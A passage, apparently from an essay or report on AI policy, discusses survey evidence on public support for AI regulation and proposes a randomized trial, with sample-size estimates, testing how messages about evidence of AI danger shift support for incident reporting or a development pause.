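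In the AI Policy Institute's other questions, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Most voters seem to want precautions, but not to insist on proof of safety if they can have mandatory standards instead.

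Uncertainty about AI's effects may make the public more cautious. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People generally preferred regulations that put safety ahead of innovation, and the preference was stronger among those who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable. This is only a correlation, and people who already fear AI may be more inclined to call it unpredictable. Still, the results suggest that people who want proof of danger before acting are a minority of the public, although they have included members of Congress.

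A good trial would recruit people who say governments should not restrict AI until someone proves it is dangerous. Researchers would first ask these people what they would do if everyone agreed the chance of catastrophe was 5%, then separately analyse those who treat a small chance as zero.

The researchers would then randomly give each person one of four texts of equal length:

1. A neutral description of how AI works.
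2. Evidence of danger, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the range of expert estimates.
3. An explanation of why conclusive proof might come too late, with examples of earlier signs that people could accept instead.
4. A mixture of the evidence and the explanation.

Afterwards, everyone would say how likely they thought a catastrophe was, what evidence would be enough for them, and whether they supported a low-burden measure (mandatory incident reports) and a high-burden one (a long pause in development). If the explanation works as intended, more people should support incident reports and be able to name the evidence they want, even if their probability estimates stay the same. If support for a pause rises just as much, the text may be making people more anxious. Asking about a danger that experts consider negligible would help check this.

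If 40% of the people who read the neutral text support incident reports, the researchers would need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 46%. They should also repeat the questions a month later, and if 30% of people drop out by then, they would have to recruit about 6,100 in total. They could then also invite everyone to write to their representative and count the letters. A smaller study of legislators' staff would be harder to arrange, but it would test the message on people who help decide how much proof a government requires.
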